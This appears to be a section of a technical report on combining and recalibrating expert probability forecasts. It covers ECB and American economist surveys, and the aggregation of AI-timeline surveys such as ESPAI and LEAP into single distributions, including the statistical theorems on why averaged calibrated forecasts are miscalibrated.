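Respondents to the European Central Bank's survey forecast growth and inflation one and two years ahead. They also give the probability that each will fall within several ranges, such as between 0.5% and 1%. These probabilities form a histogram, so researchers can test a correction based on past errors directly against the uncertainty that the experts report.

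A typical round has about 47 respondents, and many come and go. Over the years 101 people had forecast growth one year ahead, but only about half of them were present in any one round. The test of postprocessing on this survey therefore treated all of them alike and reduced each method to a single parameter, fitted to the 20 most recent observations by minimising the CRPS. Write $\bar x$ for the mean of the point forecasts and D for their variance, which economists call disagreement. The forecast variances are then

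$$\text{EMOS: }\gamma,\qquad\qquad \text{BMA: }D+\theta.$$

Both forecasts are centred on $\bar x$, with no correction for bias. This EMOS gives the experts' disagreement no weight and the BMA gives it full weight, but they scored almost the same for both variables and both horizons. The fitted θ was only slightly smaller than γ, so disagreement made up a small part of the uncertainty.

The corrected intervals were far better calibrated than the experts' own. BMA intervals that should have contained 70% of outcomes contained 68% for growth and 62% for inflation, while the corresponding intervals from the average histogram contained 38% for both. Overconfidence was widespread among the experts. In most quarters from 2010 to 2014, every respondent's histogram gave a narrower interval than BMA did.

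Much of the difference arose after the recession of 2008 and 2009. As the large errors of those years entered the training window, the BMA intervals became much wider, while the experts' histograms widened only a little. However, BMA did not predict the recession, and its intervals missed the sharpest falls.

#### Why the score hardly moved

Despite the difference in coverage, the histograms' CRPS was only slightly worse than that of the corrected forecasts, and none of the differences was significant at the 5% level. This is less strange than it looks. Suppose that outcomes fall around the central forecast in a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and that the forecaster states a normal distribution with the same centre but standard deviation σ. The expected score is

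$$E[\mathrm{CRPS}]=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}.$$

The two terms are again the average distance to the outcome and the credit for spread. The score is lowest when σ = τ, but it changes slowly on either side:

| Stated width as a share of the right width | Outcomes inside the 70% interval | Increase in CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 8% |
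| 0.75 | 56% | 2% |
| 1 | 70% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 88% | 5% |
| 2 | 96% | 16% |

A narrow forecast scores better when the outcome falls near its centre, which offsets much of what it loses when the outcome falls further away. Under these assumptions, a forecaster whose 70% intervals contain 38% of outcomes is giving intervals about half as wide as they should be, but scores only about 9% worse. Detecting a difference that small would take many outcomes, especially when one recession dominates the errors. The test used quarterly forecasts starting in 1999, and forecasts from successive quarters often missed the same recession.

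For some purposes, calibration matters much more than the CRPS suggests. For example, the chance of an outcome at least two true standard deviations above the centre is about one in 44, but a distribution half as wide as it should be gives about one in 30,000.

In this test the experts beat the simple benchmark, a normal curve centred on the latest known value, for both variables and both horizons, but the advantage was significant only for growth, and only at the 10% level. The benchmark resembles the traditional no-change forecast, which the American panel also beat, so the result is little evidence of how the European experts would have done against a forecast based on a longer record of past values.

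### When disagreement predicts error

If economists disagree more when the economy is harder to predict, a correction can use that disagreement to widen the forecast in those quarters. *Disagreement versus uncertainty* (Krüger and Nolte, 2016) used American survey forecasts to predict the distribution of several economic variables. It found that the spread of the forecasts can help if the model is simple enough to avoid overfitting. Its preferred model has one parameter, and the BMA in the euro-area test has the same form.

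The spread of a panel's forecasts may also be more useful when combined with past data than alone. *Disagreement, Uncertainty and the True Predictive Density*, a working paper on the same question, reports that sets of survey forecasts did poorly as distributions by themselves, but adding them to distributions based only on past data produced significant improvements. In Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir's study, the mixture outperformed the distribution based on past inflation for the current quarter, where the panel had information that past inflation didn't contain, but only matched it for later quarters.

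The American result differs from the European one, perhaps because the American sample was longer and disagreement varied more within it. Forecasts collected by the Bank of England between 2006 and 2012 also showed no close relation between disagreement and squared errors. Plausibly, large swings in disagreement contain information about uncertainty, while small ones are mostly noise. A short record may not include any large swings, and then a fit to it could not show whether disagreement matters.

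The effect of the forecast horizon is less clear. In the euro-area test, disagreement was of little use one and two years ahead. But *The Role of Macroeconomic and Policy Uncertainty in Density Forecast Dispersion*, which covers the American survey from 1992 to 2016, found that differences between economists' probability forecasts were related to uncertainty about the economy, especially at longer horizons. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the American study compared disagreement with economic uncertainty, not with the panel's actual error. There was also little sign in the American study that the uncertainty individual economists reported followed uncertainty about the economy, so asking experts how sure they are is not a simple substitute for measuring how much they disagree.

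### Recalibrating the economists' own distributions

A correction can also start from histograms. In the American survey, they cover growth and inflation in the current and next calendar years, so the horizon shrinks as the year goes on. A user who always wants a forecast one year ahead has to combine the two years' histograms. The obvious method is to weight them by the calendar, so that in the second quarter, for example, the current year would get three quarters of the weight and the next year one quarter.

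Ganics, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *From Fixed-event to Fixed-horizon Density Forecasts*, chose the weights to improve calibration instead. They first fitted a smooth curve to each average histogram. For each possible set of weights, they calculated the probability that the combined curves gave to values at or below each past outcome. If a forecast is calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, just as the bars of a rank histogram are level. They used the weights that came closest to an even spread over the past 60 quarters.

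The table compares the two kinds of weights on 90 outcomes, from the third quarter of 1998 to the end of 2020. The last row is for a normal curve around the survey's point forecast, with a width based on the forecast's errors over the past 60 quarters.

| Forecast | Growth: inside 70% interval | Growth: inside 90% interval | Growth: CRPS | Inflation: inside 70% interval | Inflation: inside 90% interval | Inflation: CRPS |
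|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar weights | 58% | 77% | 0.95 | 77% | 91% | 0.34 |
| Fitted weights | 67% | 77% | 0.92 | 69% | 86% | 0.35 |
| Point forecast and past errors | 76% | 91% | 0.91 | 77% | 96% | 0.33 |

The fitted weights brought the 70% intervals close to their target for both variables, but they didn't help the 90% intervals for growth, which still missed nearly a quarter of outcomes. Reweighting is limited because an average of two histograms cannot put much probability on an extreme outcome that the economists considered nearly impossible in both. For inflation, almost all the weight went to the current year's histogram because the next year's was badly miscalibrated.

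As in Europe, the scores changed little. The fitted weights lowered the CRPS for growth by 3% and raised it slightly for inflation, but neither difference was significant. They did worse at predicting whether inflation would be 1% or lower, which matters to central banks. Their Brier score was 0.124, compared with 0.115 for the calendar weights and 0.108 for the method based on past errors.

That last method does not use the histograms, yet its CRPS was at least as good as that of the fitted weights for both variables. Its 50% intervals were somewhat too wide, containing 66% of growth outcomes and 61% of inflation outcomes. A more elaborate model that adjusts its width to recent errors and forecast revisions had the best scores in the comparison, but its advantage over the fitted weights was not significant.

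The Federal Reserve's usual uncertainty intervals are based on past forecast errors. It left them out of its June 2020 economic projections because, as Ganics and colleagues explain, those errors would not have represented the uncertainty of a pandemic. The economists in the survey could still report probabilities that took the pandemic into account.

### Correcting slow updating

Bias and overconfidence are not the only regular faults in a panel's forecasts. A panel may also respond too slowly to news, so that part of each new forecast is left over from the last one. Lago Alves, Areosa and Carvalho (2026), in *Beating the “pros” with a semi-structural model of their own inflation forecasts*, tried to remove this delay from American inflation forecasts. Their model, in simplified notation, is

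$$F_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)E+\alpha F_{\text{old}}.$$

The two F's are the panel's average forecasts for the same quarter, made in successive rounds. E is the forecast the panel would give if it fully used its current information, and α measures the delay. The equation applies both to a panel in which some members haven't updated their forecasts and to one in which everyone updates cautiously because the news is unreliable.

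The delay grows with the horizon. In the best-fitting version, α was 0.06 for the quarter just ended, 0.39 for the current quarter, 0.74 for the next one and about 0.83 beyond that. If the average forecast for the current quarter was 2.0% in the last round and is now 2.6%, solving for E with α = 0.39 gives 2.0 + 0.6/0.61, or about 3.0%. The average forecast therefore rose by about 0.4 percentage points too little.

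E cannot be observed, so Lago Alves and colleagues estimated it together with a model that divides inflation into a trend, two temporary components and a seasonal pattern. They used only monthly consumer prices and the survey's forecasts. They tested the corrected forecasts from 2006 to mid-2023, refitting the model each year to the data available by then.

The 50% reduction in mean squared error reported in their abstract applies only to the current quarter. The table covers the five versions of the model that allow a different delay for the quarter just ended, each with two ways of choosing the training period. A ratio below 1 means the correction helped.

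| Quarter forecast | Mean squared error of the SPF average | Corrected error as a ratio of the SPF's |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter just ended | 0.30 | 1.08–1.26 |
| Current quarter | 2.41 | 0.53–0.58 |
| One quarter ahead | 7.22 | 0.94–0.99 |
| Two quarters ahead | 8.07 | 1.01–1.12 |
| Three quarters ahead | 8.20 | 1.01–1.08 |
| Four quarters ahead | 8.10 | 0.98–1.08 |

Even for the current quarter, mean squared error fell by 42% to 47%, which the abstract rounds up. The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) fell proportionally less, from 1.55 percentage points to between 1.13 and 1.18, but the improvement was still substantial and statistically significant. The new model may have improved the central forecast where Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir's did not because it uses the latest revision as well as the panel's long-run record.

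The corrected forecasts did about as well as the survey average from one to four quarters ahead. They did worse for the quarter just ended, because the economists' forecasts had almost no delay for the correction to remove.

The equation suggests one reason the correction fails at long horizons, even though the delay is greatest there. With α = 0.83, recovering E means multiplying the panel's latest revision by nearly six. In the example above, a revision from 2.0% to 2.6% would imply a forecast of about 5.5%. If part of the revision is noise, the correction magnifies that too. The full model does not simply divide by 1 − α, so it can dampen the noise, but it cannot add information about next year that the panel lacks.

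Lago Alves and colleagues offer a more formal explanation based on disagreement. Write $V_i$ for the variance of individual economists' errors, $V_a$ for the variance of the average forecast's errors, and $V_\pi$ for the variance of inflation itself. In a simplified version of their model, the correction helps if and only if

$$\frac{2}{1+V_a/V_\pi}<\frac{V_i}{V_a}<\frac{V_\pi}{V_a}.$$

The middle term measures disagreement, because individual errors exceed the average forecast's error only when economists differ. For example, if inflation's variance is four times that of the average forecast's errors, the middle term must lie between 1.6 and 4. Below 1.6, the economists' errors are mostly shared, and removing the delay makes the average worse. Above 4, individual forecasts are so poor that each economist would do better to always forecast inflation's long-run average.

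In the survey data, disagreement was too low for the quarter just ended, within the limits for the current quarter, and slightly too high two and three quarters ahead. This matches the test results fairly well. Disagreement was also within the limits four quarters ahead, where some versions of the correction helped slightly and others did harm.

Lago Alves and colleagues present the criterion as a way to identify promising horizons before fitting the full model. But they calculated it from the same years as the forecast test, so its agreement with the results does not independently confirm it. Calculating both error variances also requires known outcomes, so the criterion cannot be used to screen a new survey until enough of the survey's forecasts can be checked.

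## How AI survey answers become one distribution

Unlike the economists' single numbers, each answer to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a rough distribution of three pairs, each with a year and a probability. To get one distribution for the whole survey, an analyst has to fit a curve to each answer and then combine the curves. There are several ways to do each step, and the wording of the question also affects the result.

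### From three answers to a published year

AI Impacts asks about timing in two forms. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents give the number of years until a milestone has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years form, they give the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the longest period is 40 years instead of 50, because an early survey used 40 by mistake and later ones kept it for consistency. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to one form for the whole questionnaire.

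They then cleaned the answers, dropping those with a missing number and those in which the probability of reaching a milestone fell over time, which is impossible. These and a few smaller categories made up about 8% of 17,793 answers. They converted answers given as a calendar year, such as 2033, into a number of years. They kept answers of "never" but entered them as 100 million years.

Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. (These were the median answers to the three fixed-probabilities questions in 2023.) Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each such set of answers. Gamma curves start at zero and have a long right tail, which suits a waiting time. The probability that the milestone arrives within t years is

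$$F(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta}u^{k-1}e^{-u}\,du,$$

where k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) scales the total probability to 1. A computer searches for the k and θ that minimise the squared differences between the curve's three probabilities and the respondent's. Here k = 1.6 and θ = 15.5 years come within one percentage point of all three answers. The curve also supplies probabilities for years the respondent never considered, such as 70% within 30 years.

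Finally, Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' curves. For each future year, they took the mean of all the curves' probabilities of arrival by then. Statisticians call this average a linear pool. The published year is the year the pool reaches 50%.

| Milestone | Chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI | 50% | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
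| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | 10% | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | 50% | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues also give the 2016 figure for FAOL as 2136, but the discrepancy is minor compared with the other changes. In the 14 months between the last two surveys, the 50% year moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL. AI Impacts also expanded its invitations from two publication venues to six in that time, but this doesn't explain the shift, because in 2023 respondents from the two original venues differed from the rest by only about three months on HLMI and six years on FAOL.

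Those answers are three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. On 31 October 2025 it described the results as "coming soon", but a search in early December 2026 did not find them.

### How far the wording moves the answer

HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same event, since it is hard to see which occupation machines could not perform if they can do every task. Yet the 2023 respondents put the two 69 years apart, and the gap exceeded 60 years in all three surveys.

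Grace and colleagues don't know why. The two sets of questions differ in more than their definitions. Only the HLMI respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL respondents first forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking of the hardest case just before answering may well make full automation seem further away.

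A more indirect question gave a result close to the HLMI forecast. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at a constant rate, the median area would reach that level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This only loosely supports the earlier HLMI date, because nobody knows how many areas must reach human level before machines can do everything.

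Even when the definition is the same, the form of the question affects the forecast. Respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities collectively put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Because respondents were randomly assigned to a form, the gap comes from the form itself. If AI Impacts had used only one form, it would have published 2040 or 2057 instead of 2047.

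The effect is visible before anyone fits a curve. These are the median raw answers in 2023, as tabulated by Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis published by AI Impacts:

| Milestone | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within fixed periods |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

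For HLMI within 20 years, the median respondent effectively gives a 50% chance in one form and a 30% chance in the other.

It isn't clear which form is biased, or whether both are. The EMOS coefficients a and b can remove a consistent error, but only once its size can be measured from outcomes. The two forms evidently have different errors, so a correction fitted to answers in one could make answers in the other worse. Averaging the two, as AI Impacts does, gives a compromise that depends on how many people answered each form.

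Readers usually see only one of the survey's dates, without the question that produced it. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both that and the later FAOL date, and 13 gave neither. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* repeats the 2047 figure but describes HLMI as the ability to carry out most professions as well as a typical human, a much lower bar than the definition respondents were given.

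### Other ways to combine the curves

Suppose three respondents give these chances that a milestone will arrive within each period:

| | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 50% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Respondent B | 10% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Respondent C | 0% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Mean of probabilities | 20% | 37% | 53% | 70% |
| Median of probabilities | 10% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
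| Geometric mean of odds | 0% | 21% | 53% | 100% |

The mean starts above the median, because A's early confidence pulls it up, and ends below it, because C's doubts pull it down. The median therefore rises more steeply and gives a narrower distribution. Adamczewski found the same pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations in the 2023 data, with the greatest difference for FAOL. For 2080 and 2100, respondents' probabilities clustered near 0% and near 100%, and a median can jump from one cluster to the other when a few people cross over.

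An analyst could also combine the years at which respondents reach a given probability. The mean fails because a few enormous answers dominate it. In the 2023 survey, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, but the mean was 1,310. The median of the years is usable and gives the same curve as the median of the probabilities. Adamczewski prefers the median mainly for this convenience, and has "very low" confidence that it improves on the mean.

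#### Why the geometric mean of odds breaks down

The geometric mean of odds is a common recommendation for combining probabilities. It converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds of all n respondents, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability. Its appeal is that it is more sensitive than the arithmetic mean to changes in very small and very large probabilities. If one forecaster gives 10% and another lowers an estimate from 1% to 0.1%, the arithmetic mean falls only from 5.5% to about 5%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

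That sensitivity is most extreme when someone answers 0% or 100%, because that one answer then determines the result. A probability of 0 has odds of 0, which makes the whole product 0. In the example, C's answer alone sets the ten-year result to 0%. A probability of 1 has infinite odds, so A's answer alone sets the 80-year result to 100%. If one respondent answers 0% and another 100%, the product is zero times infinity, which is undefined.

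In ESPAI this would happen almost everywhere. Many respondents typed 0% or 100%, and for nearly every year many more have fitted probabilities that a computer rounds to 0 or 1. Rounding to 1 happens more readily, because a computer can store a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ but rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to 1.

The usual fix is to limit extreme answers, for example by replacing everything below 1% with 1% and everything above 99% with 99%. In the example, the ten-year result becomes 9% with these limits and 5% with limits of 0.1% and 99.9%, so the choice of limits nearly halves the result. Adamczewski considered this method too subjective for a headline result, but used it to show how heavily the arithmetic mean discounts confident answers. On the ESPAI data, the arithmetic mean roughly matches a geometric mean of odds with limits of about 10% and 90%. AI Impacts asked people when their probability would reach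 10% and 90%, so it would be odd to treat anything beyond those levels as untrustworthy.

#### Flexible curves and a combined estimate

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two of a respondent's points but usually not all three. Minimising squared differences in probability makes this worse, because it treats the gap between 90% and 99.98% as minor. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to about one in 5,000. Adamczewski judged that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

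Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, and the combined curve hardly changed. Using other families of curves or another fitting criterion also made little difference. This may be because most of the original fits were acceptable, though Adamczewski doesn't fully understand the result. The choice of curve therefore affects the headline year far less than the choice of question. Bad fits would have more effect on a correction that treats each respondent as a separate ensemble member.

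The reanalysis also merges the two milestones. Adamczewski treats tasks and occupations as two framings of one question, gives them equal weight and takes the median of all the curves:

| Question | Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together | Flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

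(The 50% year for FAOL is six years earlier in this table than in the original paper.)

The combined distribution takes 55 years to rise from 20% to 80%, compared with 79 years for the HLMI distribution and nearly 800 for the FAOL distribution. Merging two sets of answers that are decades apart produced a narrower forecast than either set alone because the median doesn't depend on how far away the outlying curves are. Adamczewski therefore recommends showing the range of opinion beside the curve. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% for automation by 2103.

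Merging the answers about tasks and occupations discourages people from quoting whichever date suits them, but it makes the forecast harder to check. If machines could do every task in 2060 and surveyors agreed that full automation of occupations came in 2070, the merged distribution would have two outcomes to be checked against. Whether a wide mean or a narrow median is better calibrated also has to be tested against outcomes, because the answers alone can't settle it.

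### Disagreement and individual uncertainty

A pool can be wide because each respondent is unsure or because confident respondents contradict one another. Write $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ for the mean and variance of respondent i's distribution and $\bar\mu$ for the average of the means. With n equally weighted respondents, the variance of the linear pool is

$$\mathrm{Var}(T)=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i^2}_{\text{individual uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

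Bayesian model averaging uses the same split, but there an analyst fits the uncertainty term to past errors, while survey respondents report it themselves. A panel of point forecasts has only the disagreement term.

The formula is of little use for ESPAI in years, since a single "never" entered as 100 million years would swamp everything else. It works better for a fixed date. If $p_i$ is respondent i's probability of arrival by then and $\bar p$ is the average, the split becomes

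$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

At 20 years, the three respondents in the example gave 80%, 30% and 1%, with a mean of 37%. The total variance is 0.233, of which 0.127 comes from individual uncertainty and 0.106 from disagreement. If all three had said 37%, the total would be the same but the disagreement would be zero, so readers can't tell from the pooled probability alone how much the respondents disagreed.

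In the real survey's fixed-years form, the mean probability of HLMI within 20 years was 34.7%, and the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%. That range suggests a standard deviation of about 0.3, so by a rough calculation disagreement accounts for around two-fifths of the total variance and individual uncertainty for the rest.

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from how the question is worded. When an analyst merges two equally large groups whose average probabilities differ by g, the difference adds g²/4 to the variance. In the fixed-years form, respondents gave HLMI an average chance of 34.7% within 20 years and FAOL 12.3%. Merging these answers adds about 0.013 to the variance, or 7% of the total. That effect is small, but the same change in wording moves the year in which the pooled probability reaches 50% by decades. This happens because the pooled curves rise so slowly that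 a modest change in probability corresponds to many years.

### LEAP and the arrival of AGI

In the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to assign probabilities to levels on a scale of technological impact by 2040, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Some individual answers changed much more than this average. Among all the participants the Institute compared, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

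The spring wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, also covered artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year they would expect this, assuming it happens.

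The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Multiplying by 80% gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065. A straight line between those points reaches 50% around 2057, so experts' even-odds date for AGI is about 2057 rather than 2050. This estimate is approximate because the medians it combines may come from different people. It also isn't a direct update of ESPAI's 2047, because HLMI includes physical work and LEAP's AGI does not.

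#### Scoring a forecast of agreement

HLMI forecasts are hard to score because AI Impacts tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The outcome could therefore depend on what machines could do if someone built them. LEAP avoids this problem by using a vote of its panelists as the outcome. The Institute can count how many panelists agree and reward accurate forecasts without appointing a judge.

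The drawback is that panelists are forecasting opinion as well as technology. A panelist could predict AI's capabilities perfectly and still score badly because most of the panel took five more years to accept that those capabilities amounted to AGI. The panel's membership may also change before the vote. And because the forecasters and judges belong to the same group, if they share too strict an idea of what AGI requires, the vote may confirm their late forecasts.

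The two-part question also needs two scores, the Brier score for the 80% forecast of agreement and the CRPS for the distribution of years. If 2100 passes without agreement, only the Brier score can be computed, because there is no year to compare with the distribution. A scorer would need the exact text that panelists saw, because a footnote in the Institute's summary defines AGI differently, as outperforming the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

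#### The scenario question

A similar question in LEAP's first wave led to a dispute over what the answers meant. The Institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would then say each one best matched reality. The experts' average answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, and the Institute originally presented these as the probabilities of the scenarios.

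*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a vote share is not a probability. A candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote does not necessarily have a 55% chance of winning. The post also argued that the scenarios might anchor respondents to fast progress, since even the slow one had AI doing about half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. A LEAP author replied that the "best matching" wording lets the slow scenario cover anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

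The objection is largely right about how to read the numbers. One panelist might be sure that 2030 will be ambiguous, with 40% of the panel choosing rapid progress. Another might think it equally likely that 80% will choose it or that nobody will. Both expect a share of 40%, but they have very different beliefs about how AI will develop.

The LEAP author defended the probabilities by citing methods that use other people's judgments in place of a directly observed outcome. This defense partly works, because the expected vote share equals the probability that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose the scenario. It equals the probability of the scenario itself only if the panel would be unanimous in every possible future and respondents report the average share they expect. With a unanimous panel, respondents who instead reported the most likely share would answer 100% for any scenario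 they thought even slightly more likely than not. By 2 December 2025 the Institute had reworded its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose rapid progress.

The rewording also determines how to score the answers. Each is a point forecast of a share, like an economist's forecast of inflation, and should be compared with the share of panelists who choose the scenario in 2030. If 25% choose rapid progress, a forecast of 23% is off by only two points. Treating the 23% as a probability and coding rapid progress as "did not happen" would instead give it a Brier score of 0.05, and a calibration curve built from such scores would not measure how accurately respondents forecast the share.

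## Why an average of good forecasts needs recalibrating

AI Impacts gets its 2047 date for HLMI by averaging the respondents' curves. That average would be miscalibrated even if every respondent were perfectly calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of different calibrated probability forecasts is never calibrated. Its probabilities stay too close to the event's long-run frequency.

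### The theorem for yes-or-no events

Suppose two forecasters predict the same kind of event many times, and each sees a different clue. The clues are independent, and each is favourable half the time. The event happens in 90% of cases when both clues are favourable, 50% when one is, and 10% when neither is. A forecaster who sees a favourable clue doesn't know the other one, so the right forecast is 70%, halfway between 90% and 50%. With an unfavourable clue the right forecast is 30%, and both forecasters are perfectly calibrated when they give these forecasts.

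| Favourable clues | Share of cases | The two forecasts | Average | How often the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 70%, 70% | 70% | 90% |
| One | 50% | 70%, 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Neither | 25% | 30%, 30% | 30% | 10% |

If two forecasters each know a different clue, the event might happen 90% of the time when both say 70%. Each is right to allow for not knowing the other's clue, but the average keeps that allowance even though the two clues together justify 90%. Changing the weights can't help, since any weighted average of 70% and 70% is 70%.

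The average still has a better Brier score than either forecaster alone (0.19 compared with 0.21), though someone who saw both clues would score 0.17.

In the general argument, $p_i$ is forecaster $i$'s probability, $w_i$ is that forecaster's weight (the weights are positive and add up to 1), $\bar p$ is the weighted average of the probabilities, and $Y$ is the outcome, coded 1 or 0. $E$ is the average over many cases.

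1. If forecaster i is calibrated, then Y averages $p_i$ in the cases where the forecast is $p_i$. Multiplying both by $p_i$ and averaging over all cases gives $E[p_iY]=E[p_i^2]$.
2. Taking the weighted sum over forecasters gives $E[\bar pY]=\sum_i w_iE[p_i^2]$.
3. The weighted average of some squares equals the square of their average plus their variance, so

$$E[\bar pY]=E[\bar p^2]+D,\qquad D=\sum_i w_iE\bigl[(p_i-\bar p)^2\bigr].$$

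4. If the average were calibrated too, step 1 would apply to it and $E[\bar pY]$ would equal $E[\bar p^2]$. That requires D = 0, which is only possible if the forecasters always agree.

The algebra also gives the direction of the error. In a regression of the outcomes on the average forecast, the slope is

$$1+\frac{D}{\mathrm{Var}(\bar p)},$$

which is above 1 whenever the forecasters ever disagree. In the example, D and the variance of the average are both 0.02, so the slope is 2. When the average rises by 40 points, from 30% to 70%, the frequency of the event rises by 80 points.

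None of the steps assumes that the forecasters are independent. They do assume that every forecaster is calibrated, and real experts often aren't.

### From probabilities to whole distributions

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extended the result to forecasts of quantities such as temperatures or dates. The proof uses the probabilities that a forecast gave to values at or below each outcome, which Ganics and colleagues also used to check the economists' histograms. For a calibrated forecast, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12.

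Write $Z_i$ for forecaster i's number. A linear pool averages the forecasters' probabilities at every value, including the one that occurs, so its own number is simply $Z=\sum_i w_iZ_i$. The variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z)=\sum_i\sum_j w_iw_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z_i,Z_j).$$

An average can't vary more than its most variable member, because no covariance between members can exceed the largest of their variances. Calibrated members each have a variance of 1/12, so their average has a lower variance unless they are perfectly correlated, which for calibrated forecasts means identical. A variance below 1/12 means that the pool is too wide, with too many outcomes falling near its middle and too few in its tails.

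The same result helps explain why linear pools have been so successful in practice. Individual forecasts are often too narrow, and pooling tends to widen them. But pooling can't correct forecasts that are all too wide. In Gneiting and Ranjan's example, the outcome has variance 1, and the forecasters all have the right centre but state variances of 2, 3 and so on, so every weighted average of their forecasts is too wide.

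Ideally, we would combine the forecasters' information instead of their forecasts, so that one person sees both clues. This is rarely possible, because there may be too much data, some of it may be confidential, and experts often can't say what their intuitions are based on.

### Averaging quantiles instead

A linear pool averages the probabilities that experts give to the outcome falling below each value. An analyst can instead average the experts' quantiles, which are the values they attach to each probability.

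Suppose two experts give normal distributions with variance 1, one centred at −1 and the other at 1. The linear pool and the quantile average both have a mean of 0. The pool has a variance of 2, half from the experts' own uncertainty and half from their disagreement, while the quantile average has a variance of 1. At the 10% level, for example, the experts' values are −2.28 and −0.28, which average −1.28, the 10% point of a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The same is true at every other level. An 80% interval runs from −1.28 to 1.28 for the quantile average and from −1.85 to 1.85 for the pool.

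The quantile average thus does not reflect disagreement about the centre, which is hard to defend when the disagreement is large. If the experts' centres were −5 and 5, the quantile average would still have a variance of 1 and would put 99.7% of its probability between −3 and 3, a range to which each expert would give a chance of about 2%. The linear pool would keep both peaks and have a variance of 26.

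Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, showed that the probability average and the quantile average always have the same mean, and that the quantile average always has the lower variance. Lower variance should help when the pool is too wide, but they argue that the shape of the quantile average can make it better even when the pool is too narrow. In their tests on growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the quantile average did better whether the pool was overconfident or underconfident.

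Evidence from other expert panels is less favourable. *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) compared ways of combining experts' judgments in 49 studies. Quantile averages were the most informative (roughly, the narrowest) but less well calibrated than the alternatives. In 28 of the studies, a test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the quantile average was statistically accurate, when two or three rejections would be expected by chance. In 15 studies, the test would reject it even at the 0.1% level.

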